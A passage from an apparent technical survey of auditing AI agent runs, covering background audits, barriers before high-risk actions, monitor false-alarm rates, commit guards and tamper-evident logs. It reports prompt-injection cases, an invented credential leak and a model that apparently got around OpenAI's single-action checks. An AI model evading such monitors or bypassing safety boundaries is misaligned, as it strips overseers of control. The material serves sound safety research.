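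Liu and colleagues intend TrajAD to check a run at fixed intervals and send the agent back to the step before the fault, but their reported tests use finished runs. Zhang and colleagues tested the harder task of auditing a run in progress. After each step, their auditor, AgentForesight-7B, reads the run so far, without access to later steps or the final outcome, and either outputs "continue" or raises an alarm.

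Their dataset contains about 2,300 runs in mathematics, coding and general agent tasks such as answering questions from several sources. Some of the faults were inserted deliberately and others occurred naturally. For the natural ones, several calls to language models had to agree on which step was responsible. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 85% of the runs and compared it with ten general models on the rest.

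| Result on unfinished runs | AgentForesight-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for naming the exact step | 66.4 | 46.6 |
| The same, general agent tasks only | 48.7 | 41.8 |
| Faulty runs with the exact step named | 59.5% | 54.0% |
| Average distance from the right step | 0.59 steps | 1.77 steps |
| Sound runs with at least one alarm | 2.4% | 43.2% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the general models, identified the right step nearly as often as the trained auditor. The two differed mainly in their false alarms. Asking for a verdict after every step gives an auditor many chances to be wrong. If errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 5.5% per verdict would produce at least one false alarm in about 43% of sound ten-step runs. A background audit that covers several steps at a time would have fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

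The 2.4% false-alarm rate needs some caution because it reflects only a handful of false alarms in a held-out set of about 345 runs in total. The sound runs were also tidier than ordinary successful runs, because a strict filter had removed any with an invalid tool call or a step that strayed from its goal. On the general agent tasks, which are closest to the invented run, the advantage over DeepSeek-V4-Pro shrinks to seven points.

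On a separate set of failed runs from other agent systems, AgentForesight-7B identified the exact step in 57.7% of cases. GPT-4.1 was the next best at 38.1%. The set contains no successful runs, so results on it don't measure false alarms.

Both auditors were trained on faults that waste effort or spoil the task, and few of these resemble a leaked credential. The faults in HINTBench are closer, because they could lead to a serious or irreversible result, such as a wrong payment or a disclosure. In one example, an agent's lookup of a hotel's address times out, but the agent tells the user that it has retrieved the address and that the hotel is directly on the beach.

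The benchmark has 596 runs with an average of 24 steps. Wang and colleagues report their main results on 536 synthetic runs, 400 risky and 136 safe. The best model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an average F1 of 80.3, compared with 91.0 for trained human evaluators. Its published scores correspond to missing 50 of the 400 risky runs (one in eight) and wrongly flagging 33 of the 136 safe runs (about one in four).

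Finding the faulty step was even harder, although an answer within three steps of the right one counted as correct. The same model scored 59.4 and the human evaluators scored 89.6. When models also had to choose the right type of fault out of twelve, the best score was 37.9.

A margin of three steps either way covers seven steps, more than a quarter of an average run. In the invented run, "step 15" would count as correctly locating the fault at step 12. Someone who relied on that answer might deal with the mirror and leave the credential in the branch.

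Longer reasoning did not reliably help. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 was slightly worse at detecting risky runs than with low effort, but slightly better at locating the risky steps. Specialised safety models, used as supplied, did worse than most general models. A version of AgentDoG, a model trained to judge agents' behaviour, reached an accuracy of 73.3%, slightly below the 74.6% that would result from calling every run risky.

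These figures probably overstate the auditors' accuracy. Three reviewers examined 1,147 candidate runs, and Wang and colleagues kept only the runs that all three accepted. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the disputed cases, which an auditor would still have to judge in practice.

### A risk score from hidden states

Each layer of a language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers called hidden states. These can contain information about the text that would not appear in the model's answers, even if someone asked for it. TRACES estimates how risky a run has become from the hidden states of a separate observer model, so it doesn't need access to the agent's internals.

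The observer processes the record, and TRACES takes its hidden state at each of the agent's actions. It compares this state with eight patterns learned from earlier runs. A small network then combines the result with the change since the previous action and a running summary of everything before it. The output is

qₜ = P(the run will be unsafe | the first t steps).

The system raises an alarm when qₜ passes a threshold.

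Labelling every step of every training run would be expensive, so Li and colleagues used only one label per run, safe or unsafe. In a safe run, training pushes the score down at every step. In an unsafe run of T steps, it pushes the score up with a weight of

wₜ = max(0, (t/T − ρ) / (1 − ρ))^γ,

where ρ sets the point in the run at which the pressure starts and γ how sharply it grows. The early steps of an unsafe run therefore have little or no weight, since nothing may have gone wrong yet.

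In one example, an agent adds personal information to a customer database, uses access tokens for increasingly sensitive operations, and then creates a payment session that the user has not confirmed. The score rises sharply at the sixth step, before the payment. AgentDoG, which Li and colleagues retrained for the comparison, assigns high risk only near the end.

Their main test used ATBench, a set of 1,000 agent runs averaging about nine turns, with 200 held back for testing. After reading the whole run, the better version of TRACES judged 85.5% of the test runs correctly, and retrained AgentDoG 82.5%. TRACES caught 91.9% of the unsafe runs and AgentDoG 73.7%. But the published scores imply that TRACES also flagged 21 of the 101 safe runs, compared with nine for AgentDoG. Much of the difference between them therefore comes from trading more false alarms for fewer misses.

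TRACES has a clearer lead on unfinished runs. Li and colleagues scored each run after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its steps and measured how often an unsafe run scored higher than a safe one, which would be 50% by chance. The two versions of TRACES averaged 77.9% and 82.2%, compared with 62.9% for the best other auditor.

The score is less useful after it has triggered an alarm, because it does not identify which step was wrong or why, so it doesn't show what to repair. It is also partly a prediction. A high score after 20% of a run may mean that similar runs often end badly, although the agent has not yet made a mistake. An agent held for repair at that point would have nothing to fix.

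Li and colleagues examined the steps that activated each learned pattern most strongly. For one pattern, 96.7% of those steps came from unsafe runs, and they typically showed an agent that received irrelevant web pages and carried on regardless. That behavior is a sensible warning sign, but the pattern may partly reflect how the benchmark's unsafe runs were made. The agent in the invented run, by contrast, gets a normal result at every step. When the researchers trained TRACES on ATBench and tested it on other benchmarks, it still caught many unsafe runs but separated safe from unsafe partial runs less well than a version trained on those benchmarks.

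A risk score could still help decide when to run a slower audit. A language model could then read the record and supply the step, the reason and the evidence.

### Accuracy on unfinished runs

Two of these studies each tested an auditor on both finished and unfinished runs. Wang and colleagues cut each risky HINTBench run just after its first risky action and mixed these shortened runs with 400 fault-free partial runs. Li and colleagues counted the alarms that TRACES raised before the last step. The table gives their detection and false-alarm rates, most of them calculated from the published scores.

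| Auditor | Faulty runs caught, finished | Faulty runs caught, unfinished | Sound runs flagged, finished | Sound runs flagged, unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 on HINTBench | 88% | 40% | 24% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 on HINTBench | 86% | 45% | 40% | 13% |
| TRACES on ATBench | 92% | 41% | 21% | 13% |

All three auditors caught less than half of the faulty runs before the runs ended, but more than 85% afterwards. They also raised fewer false alarms on unfinished runs, so they were less likely to flag any unfinished run, faulty or not. A lower threshold would catch more faulty runs but raise more false alarms. Li and colleagues trained a version of TRACES with every step of an unsafe run labelled unsafe. It raised an early alarm on 87% of the unsafe runs, but also on about 65% of the safe ones.

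HINTBench cuts the trajectory just after the fault, which is the hardest point for an audit because the consequences are not yet in the record. In the invented run, the audit before the public push would have more evidence, because it would also cover the seven steps after the credential was written, including the sync to the mirror. Its accuracy would probably fall between the two columns, but neither study measured detection at a chosen number of steps after the fault.

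Gu and colleagues come closer to this question because they recorded when the auditor first intervened. Their monitor, StepSafe, can let an action proceed, ask the user a question or stop the agent. In training, they rewarded it for letting the agent continue before any risk was visible, for asking while an answer could still help, and for stopping the agent at the last step where that could prevent the harm. StepSafe is a gate that judges each action before the action runs, but it decides from the history so far, as a background audit would.

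The monitor was tested on 4,033 runs from five benchmarks. An unsafe run counted as caught only if the monitor intervened by the last step at which the harm was preventable. A safe run counted as flagged if the monitor intervened even once.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs caught in time | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 77.8% | 11.5% |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 78.3% | 25.2% |
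| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 72.4% | 20.0% |
| AgentDoG | 91.8% | 58.7% |

These results are much better than those on HINTBench's partial runs, but the comparison is loose. The models here are newer, the benchmarks include attacks and openly harmful requests, and the monitor receives the dangerous action itself before it runs. HINTBench's cases may be subtler.

AgentDoG's false-alarm rate varied greatly with the set-up. In Li and colleagues' test, a version trained on the same benchmark read each finished run once and flagged about 9% of the safe runs. Here, the released model judged each run step by step and flagged nearly 59% of the safe runs. Because it flagged so many safe runs, its high detection rate is not evidence that it can tell unsafe runs from safe ones.

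In most of 1,260 unsafe runs with at least one earlier action, the larger StepSafe model first intervened before the last step at which the harm could be prevented. It first intervened exactly at that step in 29.3% of runs and missed 10.9%. Intervening earlier prevents the harm but may also stop work that was still harmless.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether monitors could tell apart safe and unsafe runs of the same task, using 327 pairs across 36 tasks. The smaller StepSafe model classified both runs correctly in 75.5% of the pairs, flagged both in 16.5% and passed both in 7.3%. The model it was trained from flagged both in 55%.

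All these tests contain a far higher proportion of faulty runs than ordinary work probably does. If 100 of 10,000 runs were faulty, an auditor that performed as Claude Sonnet 5 did in this test would catch about 78 of them and flag about 1,140 sound runs, so only 6% of its alarms would be real. An auditor with AgentForesight-7B's false-alarm rate of 2.4% would raise about 240 false alarms instead. Each false alarm would block a sound run's high-risk steps until someone established that there was nothing to repair, so the auditor's reason and evidence matter as much as its verdict.

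## Running the audit in the background and waiting for it before high-risk steps

Some systems already keep working while a slow check runs. *Sherlock* (2025), which aims to make chains of LLM calls more reliable, starts a verifier as soon as one stage finishes and runs the next stages in the meantime. If the verifier rejects the output, Sherlock discards everything that depended on it and returns to the failed stage. This works because intermediate text is easy to discard. An agent with a background audit has to wait for the audit to catch up before taking a step it can't undo, such as a public push.

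### The scheduling algorithm

The scheduler tracks the last step of the audited prefix (a), the last step the latest audit will cover (last), and whether the run is on hold. The call audit(m) reads the log up to step m and judges the steps after a, using the earlier steps as context.

```
a = 0;  last = 0;  hold = false

Before step n:
    append the proposed action to the log
    if the step gate blocks the action, refuse it
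    if the step is low-risk, run it
    if the step is high-risk:
        if hold, refuse it
        if last < n-1, start audit(n-1) and set last = n-1
        wait until a >= n-1, or hold, or the time limit passes
        if hold or a < n-1, refuse it
        if the action breaks a condition from an earlier audit, refuse it
        run it, provided the audited state still holds

After step n:
    append the result to the log
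    if n - last >= k, or a trigger fires, start audit(n) and set last = n

When audit(m) returns:
    pass:       a = max(a, m); save any conditions
    fail:       a = max(a, m); hold = true
    undecided:  leave a alone; last = a
```

A smaller interval k leaves fewer steps to audit while the agent waits at a barrier, but it requires more audits overall. *AgentTrust* (2026), a system that intercepts agents' tool calls, gives a reason not to set k to 1, since a typical Claude Code session exceeds 100,000 tokens and having a model reread all of it at every step is slow and expensive.

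Triggers start an audit early when something looks suspicious. *AgentTrust* includes a detector that fires when part of any of seven known sequences, such as data theft or credential harvesting, has occurred. A similar detector could start an audit when the agent copies a credential at step 12 of the invented run, and the audit might finish before the sync at step 15. The audit could stop the sync only if the gate rated that step as high-risk.

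The saved conditions let the gate catch a risk that both checks would otherwise miss. Suppose that the gate correctly rates the sync as high-risk. The audit of steps 1 to 14 finds a credential in a local file and passes, because that is routine. The gate also passes the sync, because it looks ordinary. Neither check has covered the sync and the credential together. The audit therefore has to attach a condition to its pass, such as "do not share this branch while it contains the credential", which the gate can check quickly. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving its auditor the pending action along with the history, but then an audit has to run before every such action, even if the audit of the earlier steps is up to date.

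Much of what this algorithm needs already exists. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta in which an agent must write each intended action to a shared log before it runs. Separate programs called voters vote on the intended action, a decider counts the votes, and an executor runs the action if it is approved. An administrator sets the voting rule, which can range from requiring no votes to requiring particular voters to agree. A barrier could be another rule that requires a verdict on every earlier log entry before a high-risk action can run.

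Balakrishnan and colleagues tested a rule-based voter with an LLM that could override it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions, the voter and LLM together stopped every unwanted action by one model and reduced that model's success on ordinary tasks by 3%. The votes came before each action, so the result supports the logging and voting mechanism but not audits that run behind the agent.

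### The credential case step by step

In the invented run, k is 10 and the gate wrongly classifies the mirror as a purely internal server. The table shows the run up to the public push.

| Moment | Event | Audited prefix | Audit lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 10 | The first background audit starts | 0 | 10 |
| After step 12 | The agent has copied the credential, a low-risk step | 0 | 12 |
| After step 13 | The audit of steps 1 to 10 passes | 10 | 3 |
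| After step 15 | The branch is on the mirror | 10 | 5 |
| Step 20 proposed | The push waits, and an audit of steps 11 to 19 starts | 10 | 9 |
| Verdict | The audit fails, and the scheduler refuses the push | 19 | 0 |

The barrier keeps the credential off the public repository if the auditor recognises the fault, but the contractor still has a copy. A shorter interval would not have helped much. With k = 5, an audit would have started after step 15, when the branch was already on the mirror, although the run might have been in a hold before the agent proposed the push.

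The scheduler runs low-risk steps even during a hold, so no audit could have stopped the sync, however early the audit finished. If the gate had rated the sync high-risk, it would have waited for an audit of steps 11 to 14, and the condition attached to that audit would have blocked it.

### Timeouts and late verdicts

An auditor can be slow or unavailable, so the barrier needs a time limit and a rule for what happens when it expires. *AgentTrust* argues that guardrails should fail safe when the model behind them is unavailable. The pseudocode follows this advice by refusing the step. If it allowed the step instead, every high-risk action would go through after a short delay during an outage.

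If high-risk steps are refused when the audit times out, an auditor outage also stops every release, and for a few actions the delay is dangerous. Revoking a leaked credential affects systems outside the workspace and is hard to reverse, but the contractor keeps access while the agent waits. An operator could list such protective actions in advance and allow them when the audit times out.

Cordon, a system by Chen and colleagues, validates a whole history before releasing its effects but lets the agent continue in the meantime. It holds outward-facing actions in an outbox and writes local changes to a separate copy. The agent has to wait only if its next step depends on a reply from an outside service.

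A verdict that arrives after the time limit is still useful. If it is a pass, the agent can propose the refused step again. If it is a failure and the operator had already allowed the step, the hold can only block later high-risk steps and start the repair.

Two audits may also give conflicting results. For example, an audit of steps 1 to 10 might report a failure after a later audit has already passed steps 1 to 19. The pseudocode imposes a hold after any failure, which is cautious but gives the auditor more chances to raise a false alarm. Running one audit at a time avoids most of these conflicts but makes the wait longer when a high-risk step comes up during an audit.

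The barrier before step 60, the last step of the run, ensures that an audit has covered steps 1 to 59, but no later high-risk step triggers an audit of step 60 itself. The run therefore needs a closing audit, and someone has to be there to receive the verdict.

### Several agents sharing state

Suppose one agent edits the library and copies the credential, and a second agent publishes the library. The second agent's trajectory contains only a download, a build and a push, so an audit of all its steps before the push can find nothing wrong, even though the push will release the credential. The barrier must cover the first agent's steps as well.

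One solution is a common log. Liu and colleagues' auditor receives the steps of an agent and all its sub-agents in a single order. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) produces such an order by routing simultaneous tool calls through one writer. It also marks which calls ran at the same time, because the order of entries in the log may not match the order of cause and effect. With a common log, the barrier should fix its target when an agent proposes the high-risk step. Otherwise, other agents could keep adding steps and postpone the push indefinitely.

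LogAct instead gives each agent its own log and lets agents send messages to one another's logs. A barrier across separate logs would need one prefix per agent. If dⱼ is the last step of agent j that could have influenced the push, and aⱼ is the end of that agent's audited prefix, the push waits until

aⱼ ≥ dⱼ for every agent j.

Cordon formalizes "could have influenced" as an effect's dependency set, which contains every earlier event whose information or state flowed into the effect, directly or through other events. Waiting for audits of only these events would be faster than waiting for every agent's audit, but riskier, since one missed link between the credential and the build would let the push through. When one agent delegates work to another, Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder stores a reference to the original request in the second agent's log, which makes at least that kind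 of link explicit.

### When the state changes after the verdict

A verdict describes the state that the auditor read, and that state can change before the action runs. A colleague might add a secret to the branch after the audit, or an administrator might withdraw permission for the database change at step 40. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race.

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how well different commit guards handle this problem. A commit guard is a condition that the database checks in the same operation as the write. The tests covered sixteen operations, including deleting a file, granting a role and migrating a database schema. In the main experiment, a second program changed something just before the agent's write, the worst possible moment. Some changes, such as revoking an approval, made the action unsafe, while others,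 such as adding an audit note, were harmless.

| Protection | Condition for the write | Harmless changes that blocked it | Unsafe writes, share of all trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 45.5% |
| Separate check | The action was safe a moment earlier | 0% | 45.5% |
| Global guard | Nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 0% |
| Version guard | The record has not changed | 80% | 0% |
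| Predicate guard | The facts that make the action safe still hold | 0% | 0% |

A separate check was no better than none because the experiment forced the change to happen between the check and the write. With more natural timing, that gap was very short, and the separate check allowed unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts. A trajectory audit leaves a much longer gap, so it is more like an agent that reads the state, thinks for 0.3 seconds and then writes without checking again. With sixteen other programs making mostly harmful changes, 66% of such writes were unsafe. Few real databases have so many harmful changes, but the result shows why an audit verdict needs a final check at the point of action.

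The predicate guard protects only against dangers that someone has written into its conditions, even though it looks ideal in the table. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that its conditions didn't cover, such as a file gaining a new user just before the agent deleted it, and the guard missed all five. The two cruder guards stopped three of them, because they react to changes in the record whether or not anyone foresaw the danger.

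The source of the version number also matters. When the guard used the number in the agent's proposal, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, because models sometimes gave a different number from the one they had received. No decisions led to an unsafe write when the software running the agent kept the number itself. In another test, a separate service checked authorisation before the write, and 9.1% of writes were unsafe when permission could be revoked between the check and the write. An audit verdict also comes from a separate service, so Zheng and colleagues' suggested remedy applies to it. They suggest tying the decision to the write, for example with a token that the database validates.

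In the invented run, the verdict could include the exact version of the branch that the auditor read, and the scheduler would push only that version. For the database change at step 40, a predicate guard could check that the change is still compatible and approved. Many outside services don't accept such conditions, so the best the scheduler can do for an email is to repeat the quick checks just before sending it.

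The wording of a refusal affects whether a model retries. In 1,839 cases where no retry was safe, four small models retried 48.2% of the time when the message stated only that the version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the record. They retried 1.6% of the time when the message named the failed condition and gave its current value.

### What the log must contain

Nian and colleagues list five properties that an audit's record needs before anyone can reach a defensible verdict. Each has a counterpart in the invented run.

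| Property | Question | What the credential case requires |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | What the agent copied at step 12, not just the file names |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Any blocked attempts, retries and approvals |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether the action broke a rule? | The mirror's access list at step 15 |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The chain from the user's request to the tool that ran the sync |
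| Evidence integrity | Is the record genuine? | Proof that nobody has altered the entry for step 12 |

They also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can decide from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many events the log contains. Without the access list, for example, nobody can tell whether step 15 broke a rule against sharing secrets with outsiders. The pseudocode therefore includes "undecided" as a verdict and does not let it open the barrier.

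The agent must not write the log, since it may misreport what it read or did. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) takes its evidence only from channels that agents cannot manipulate, including records of tool calls, file access and messages between components, and snapshots of the environment before and after the run. LogAct's rule of recording the intention before the action also helps after a crash, because the auditor can tell from an intention without a result that the action may have taken effect.

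Hash chains make later tampering visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and each entry contains the hash of the one before it:

prevᵢ = H(eᵢ₋₁).

If someone edits the entry for step 12, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 13. To hide the edit, they would have to rewrite every later entry, and a copy of a recent hash kept elsewhere would expose that. Nian and colleagues rank this kind of log above one that only forbids deletion and below one with digital signatures, which outsiders can verify without trusting the operator.

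In tests on synthetic workloads, Bindschaedler and colleagues' full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and attempt to show different histories to different readers. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. But a hash chain cannot show that every action was logged, and an attacker who controls the machine can add false entries.

Some faults are not visible in the tool calls. When an agent's history becomes too long for the model, the surrounding software often replaces older parts with a summary (compaction). If the summary omits the user's instruction to keep the branch private, every later call may look reasonable to an auditor that reads the same summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which compaction kept only 17% of users' constraints on average. It proposes recording the constraints before and after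 each compaction, with a pointer to the full text.

Notes that an agent saves for later sessions need similar care. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model that Shah and Kathrotia cite, merging old notes preserved a claim but lost the limits on its use. A log of memory writes should therefore record each note's source, its author and how far to trust it. Otherwise, a note that the branch is clean could mislead another agent weeks later, and no audit could trace the mistake back to this run.

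Shah and Kathrotia compared three kinds of log on 240 runs, half of which contained a deliberate fault such as a lost constraint or a reused approval.

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| Standard tracing of the agent's activity | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Records of every transfer, including compaction and memory | 98.3% | 0% |

The same researchers designed both the records and the faults, so the 98.3% result mainly confirms that the records contain the information these faults require. The poor result for tool calls is more informative because many agent logs contain little besides tool calls.

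A complete log is itself a risk because it would contain the credential from step 12. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store and putting only hashes and pointers in the main log. The auditor still needs access to that store to tell the live credential from a placeholder.

### OpenAI's monitor of action sequences

OpenAI already uses the internal monitor it described in July 2026. It added the monitor, among other changes, before restoring access to the model that had got around checks on single actions. The monitor reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session if it finds signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a constraint from the user. The user can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

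When OpenAI replayed earlier cases of misbehaviour, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity. But it gave no numbers. The model also doesn't repeat the same behaviour on every replay, so when a misaligned action doesn't recur, it is hard to tell whether the safeguards stopped it.

One of the misses was a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on a machine. It timed out before it ran, which helps explain the mild rating. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, though it relied on the same safeguards to detect any. The company called the first version deliberately conservative and was still tuning it to reduce needless interruptions.

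The monitor resembles a trajectory audit that can trigger a pause. OpenAI doesn't describe a barrier, which would make a risky action wait until the monitor has read all the steps before that action. If the monitor falls behind, the action may run before the monitor has read them.

### Auditing the whole history at every boundary

The fully synchronous alternative is to audit the whole history before each consequential action and make the agent wait every time. Liu and colleagues call these boundary actions. They change another system, send information out, leave a lasting change in stored data, or deliver a final result. The category is broader than high-risk steps. It includes the edit at step 12, because the configuration file remains after the run.

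This approach was tested against prompt injection, in which text planted in a file or tool result influences an agent. In one case, a false note about a failed refund led an agent to pay $3,612.59 that it did not owe. The payment came several steps after the agent read the note, and the rest of the task proceeded normally.

Their auditor, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), first identifies what the user asked for and which parts of the history an attacker could have written. It then divides the pending action into elements, such as the recipient and the amount, and traces where each value came from and what led the agent to choose it. PAA blocks the action if two conditions hold. The first is that a source an attacker could reach has changed an element in an important way without the user's authorization. The second is that the same source either steered the decision without authority or conflicts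 with other evidence. Ordinary code checks that the passages PAA quotes appear in the record.

The last conditions matter because legitimate work also depends on outside data. Blocking every action influenced by text an attacker could control would have stopped 84% to 100% of the actions that should have run.

The benchmark contains 479 pairs of runs by Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with one attacked run and one ordinary run in each pair. The runs include 3,112 boundary actions, of which 1,140 advanced an attack.

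| Auditor | Model | Claude Code: caught | Claude Code: wrongly blocked | Codex: caught | Codex: wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAA | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.1% | 6.0% | 86.0% | 7.7% |
| PAA | GPT-5.5 | 88.9% | 21.9% | 67.9% | 14.0% |
| ARGUS | Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.1% | 32.5% | 47.3% | 15.8% |
| AgentDoG | Its own | 40.1% | 40.9% | 31.9% | 27.2% |

These figures count a missing verdict as permission. This puts ARGUS, an earlier auditor that traces the sources of an action, at a disadvantage because it does not judge final messages. On tool calls alone, ARGUS with Claude Sonnet 5 caught 75% to 78% of harmful actions but wrongly blocked 20% to 48% of harmless ones. AgentDoG's input limit cut off part of the record in 17% of the Claude Code cases and 42% of the Codex cases, which could happen in any audit of long runs.

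Replaying the verdicts in order better shows what a user would experience. With Claude Sonnet 5, PAA's first block fell on a harmful action in about 88% of the attacked runs. PAA interrupted 5% to 7% of the ordinary runs that could be interrupted, and withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of ordinary runs. Liu and colleagues tested blocking only on recorded runs, not on a live agent, and did not study what should happen after a block.

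The results may not carry over to the credential case, because PAA looks for the influence of planted text and nobody planted any there. PAA was also weakest on code review, where it caught 33% to 78% of the harmful actions, depending on the agent and the model.

Synchronous auditing has the advantage of checking every consequential action before it runs. It would have caught both the edit at step 12 and the sync at step 15 in time to examine them first. The benchmark runs had about 25 tool calls but only about three boundary actions each, so the agent would seldom have to stop. Synchronous auditing is probably the better choice for such work, since it needs no interval, triggers or catch-up audits. Background auditing becomes more attractive when a coding agent makes dozens of lasting edits, because synchronous auditing would make each edit wait for an audit of an ever longer history.

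## What audits cost in time, tokens and late detection

The time background auditing saves depends on how long an audit takes and how often the agent has to wait for one. No published work measures both for this design, so the figures for the invented run use assumed values. Measurements of related auditors help show how realistic those values are.

### Waiting time in a 60-step run

Let sᵢ be the time that step i takes, including the time the model needs to choose the action, and gᵢ the time that the gate takes to check it. For a high-risk step h, let Pₕ be the moment when the agent proposes the step and Fₕ the moment when an audit of all earlier steps finishes. If no audit fails, the task time is

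T = Σᵢ (sᵢ + gᵢ) + Σₕ max(0, Fₕ − Pₕ).

The total time is the sum of each step's own time and the gate's time on it, plus any time the agent waits for the audit before a high-risk step. That wait is zero if the audit finishes before the agent proposes the step.

Suppose each of the 60 steps takes 4 s and each gate check 0.2 s. An audit of the full history takes 20 s. A catch-up audit, which reads only the steps since the last completed audit, takes 3 s. The gate rates steps 20, 40 and 60 as high-risk and misses the sync at step 15.

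| Arrangement | Waiting for audits | Task time |
|---|---|---|
| Step gates alone | 0 s | 252 s |
| Full audit before every step | 60 × 20 = 1,200 s | 1,452 s |
| Full audit before the three high-risk steps only | 3 × 20 = 60 s | 312 s |
| Background audits, with a catch-up audit before each high-risk step | 3 × 3 = 9 s | 261 s |
| The same, if all 60 steps are high-risk | 60 × 3 = 180 s | 432 s |

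These figures overstate the time full audits take, because an audit early in the run covers only a short record. If audit time rose linearly with the length of the record, reaching 20 s at 60 steps, the task would take 842 s with an audit before every step and 291 s with audits before only the three high-risk steps.

Most of the time saved comes from making fewer steps wait. Auditing before three steps instead of 60 saves 1,140 s, and adding background audits saves another 51 s. For a run like this one, an operator could reasonably skip the background audits and accept three waits of 20 s. Background audits save more time when more steps have to wait, since each catch-up audit is 17 s shorter than a full one. With 11 high-risk steps, the task would take 472 s with full audits and 285 s with catch-up audits.

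Even so, the total wait stays short only while high-risk steps are rare. Each high-risk step adds a 3 s wait, so up to eight of them add less than 10% to the 252 s the task takes with gates alone. Treating every change to the environment as high-risk would cause 8 to 11 waits, adding 24 to 33 s. If all 60 steps were high-risk, the task would take 71% longer than with gates alone.

The 261 s also depends on when the background audits start. Under the scheduling rules described earlier, with an audit every ten steps, audits start after steps 39 and 59, each time immediately before the agent proposes a high-risk step. If the scheduler makes the agent wait for those 20-second audits, the task takes up to 295 s. Starting a separate catch-up audit keeps each wait at 3 s, but the auditor then reads the same steps twice.

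False alarms could cause more delay than waiting for audits to finish. Suppose a person needs five minutes to establish that a failed audit was wrong. AgentForesight-7B raised a false alarm in 2.4% of sound runs, which would add an average of 7 s per run. Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly intervened in 11.5% of safe runs in the StepSafe tests, which would add about 35 s per run. The agent can keep doing low-risk work during the review, so the real delay may be shorter. But an operator who shortens audits at the expense of accuracy could easily lose more time to false alarms than the shorter audits save.

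### Measured audit times

Cong and colleagues measured a much faster audit than the one assumed here. Their auditor calls a model once for each proposed action. In the main tests, that model was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The median audit took 430 ms and cost about $0.0028, and one audit in twenty took 1.9 s or longer.

| Method | Median time | Cost per action | State-dependent violations missed |
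|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules that read the earlier steps | 31 ms | Under $0.0001 | 92% |
| Llama Guard 3, a content classifier | 96 ms | $0.0002 | 100% |
| GuardAgent, which reasons over the trajectory | 510 ms | $0.0032 | 39% |
| Auditor that reconstructs the state | 430 ms | $0.0028 | 4% |

The auditor in the last row is not quite comparable with the other methods, because the researchers used it to judge them and did not test it as a guardrail. It also wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless workflows. Still, the two fast methods missed nearly all the violations that depended on the history, so their speed is of little use for a trajectory audit.

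If each audit takes 430 ms, auditing all 60 steps of the invented run before they happen would add 26 s and cost 17 cents. The task would then take 278 s, of which background audits could save at most 26 s. The choice between synchronous and background auditing therefore depends heavily on whether an audit takes half a second or 20 seconds.

Both figures are plausible for different auditors. In Cong and colleagues' example workflows, the agent takes about five steps before the audited action, and the auditor's answer is short. The record of the invented run is much longer, and an auditor may need to reason at length to connect steps 12 and 15. If a model produces a token every 10 ms, 2,000 tokens of reasoning take 20 s, even if it reads the record instantly.

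If the agent waited only for audits of actions with external effects, as Cong and colleagues suggest, the three audits in the invented run would take 1.3 s in total at the median. Sampling the other actions works better with an auditor that reads the whole history. If the sample skips step 12, that auditor can still find the credential later, but one that judges only the proposed action will never check that step. The measurements exclude the logging, rollback and human review that Cong and colleagues say a live system would need for flagged actions.

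Simple detectors of suspicious sequences are far quicker. The one in *AgentTrust* takes about 1.6 ms per action, most of the 1.8 ms that the system's rules take in total. Switching the detector off did not change accuracy, but the test presented each action on its own, so the detector had no sequences to find and the result doesn't show whether it is useful.

Other work includes few measurements of time. Dantas and colleagues compared six systems that check agents as they run, and only AgentSpec came with a measurement, in milliseconds per rule. None of the 38 studies in their review, whose search ended in May 2026, reported how checking changed the time of a complete task. Safety Sentry's later tests come closer. The guard made each step take about 42% longer, but that figure is still for single steps.

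The review also compares how the computation needed for formal checks grows. AgentSpec's monitor takes a constant amount of computation per action, however long the run, and so does updating the true-or-false value that tracks whether the repository is clean. Checking a temporal rule against a model of everything the agent might do takes much more, and the amount can grow exponentially with the length of the rule. The systems in the review handled plans of only 5 to 30 actions, so exhaustive checking is probably impractical for a 60-step run.

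### Rereading the history

If every audit starts again from the beginning, the amount of reading grows much faster than the run. Suppose that each step adds 1,000 tokens to the log. Auditing the full history after every one of n steps requires

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n(n + 1)/2

tokens, which is 1.83 million for 60 steps. Auditing after every tenth step requires 10,000 + 20,000 + … + 60,000 = 210,000 tokens. The log itself contains only 60,000, so even the less frequent audits read it 3.5 times over. A run of 600 steps would need about 180 million tokens with an audit after every step and 18 million with one after every tenth, because the total grows roughly with the square of the run's length.

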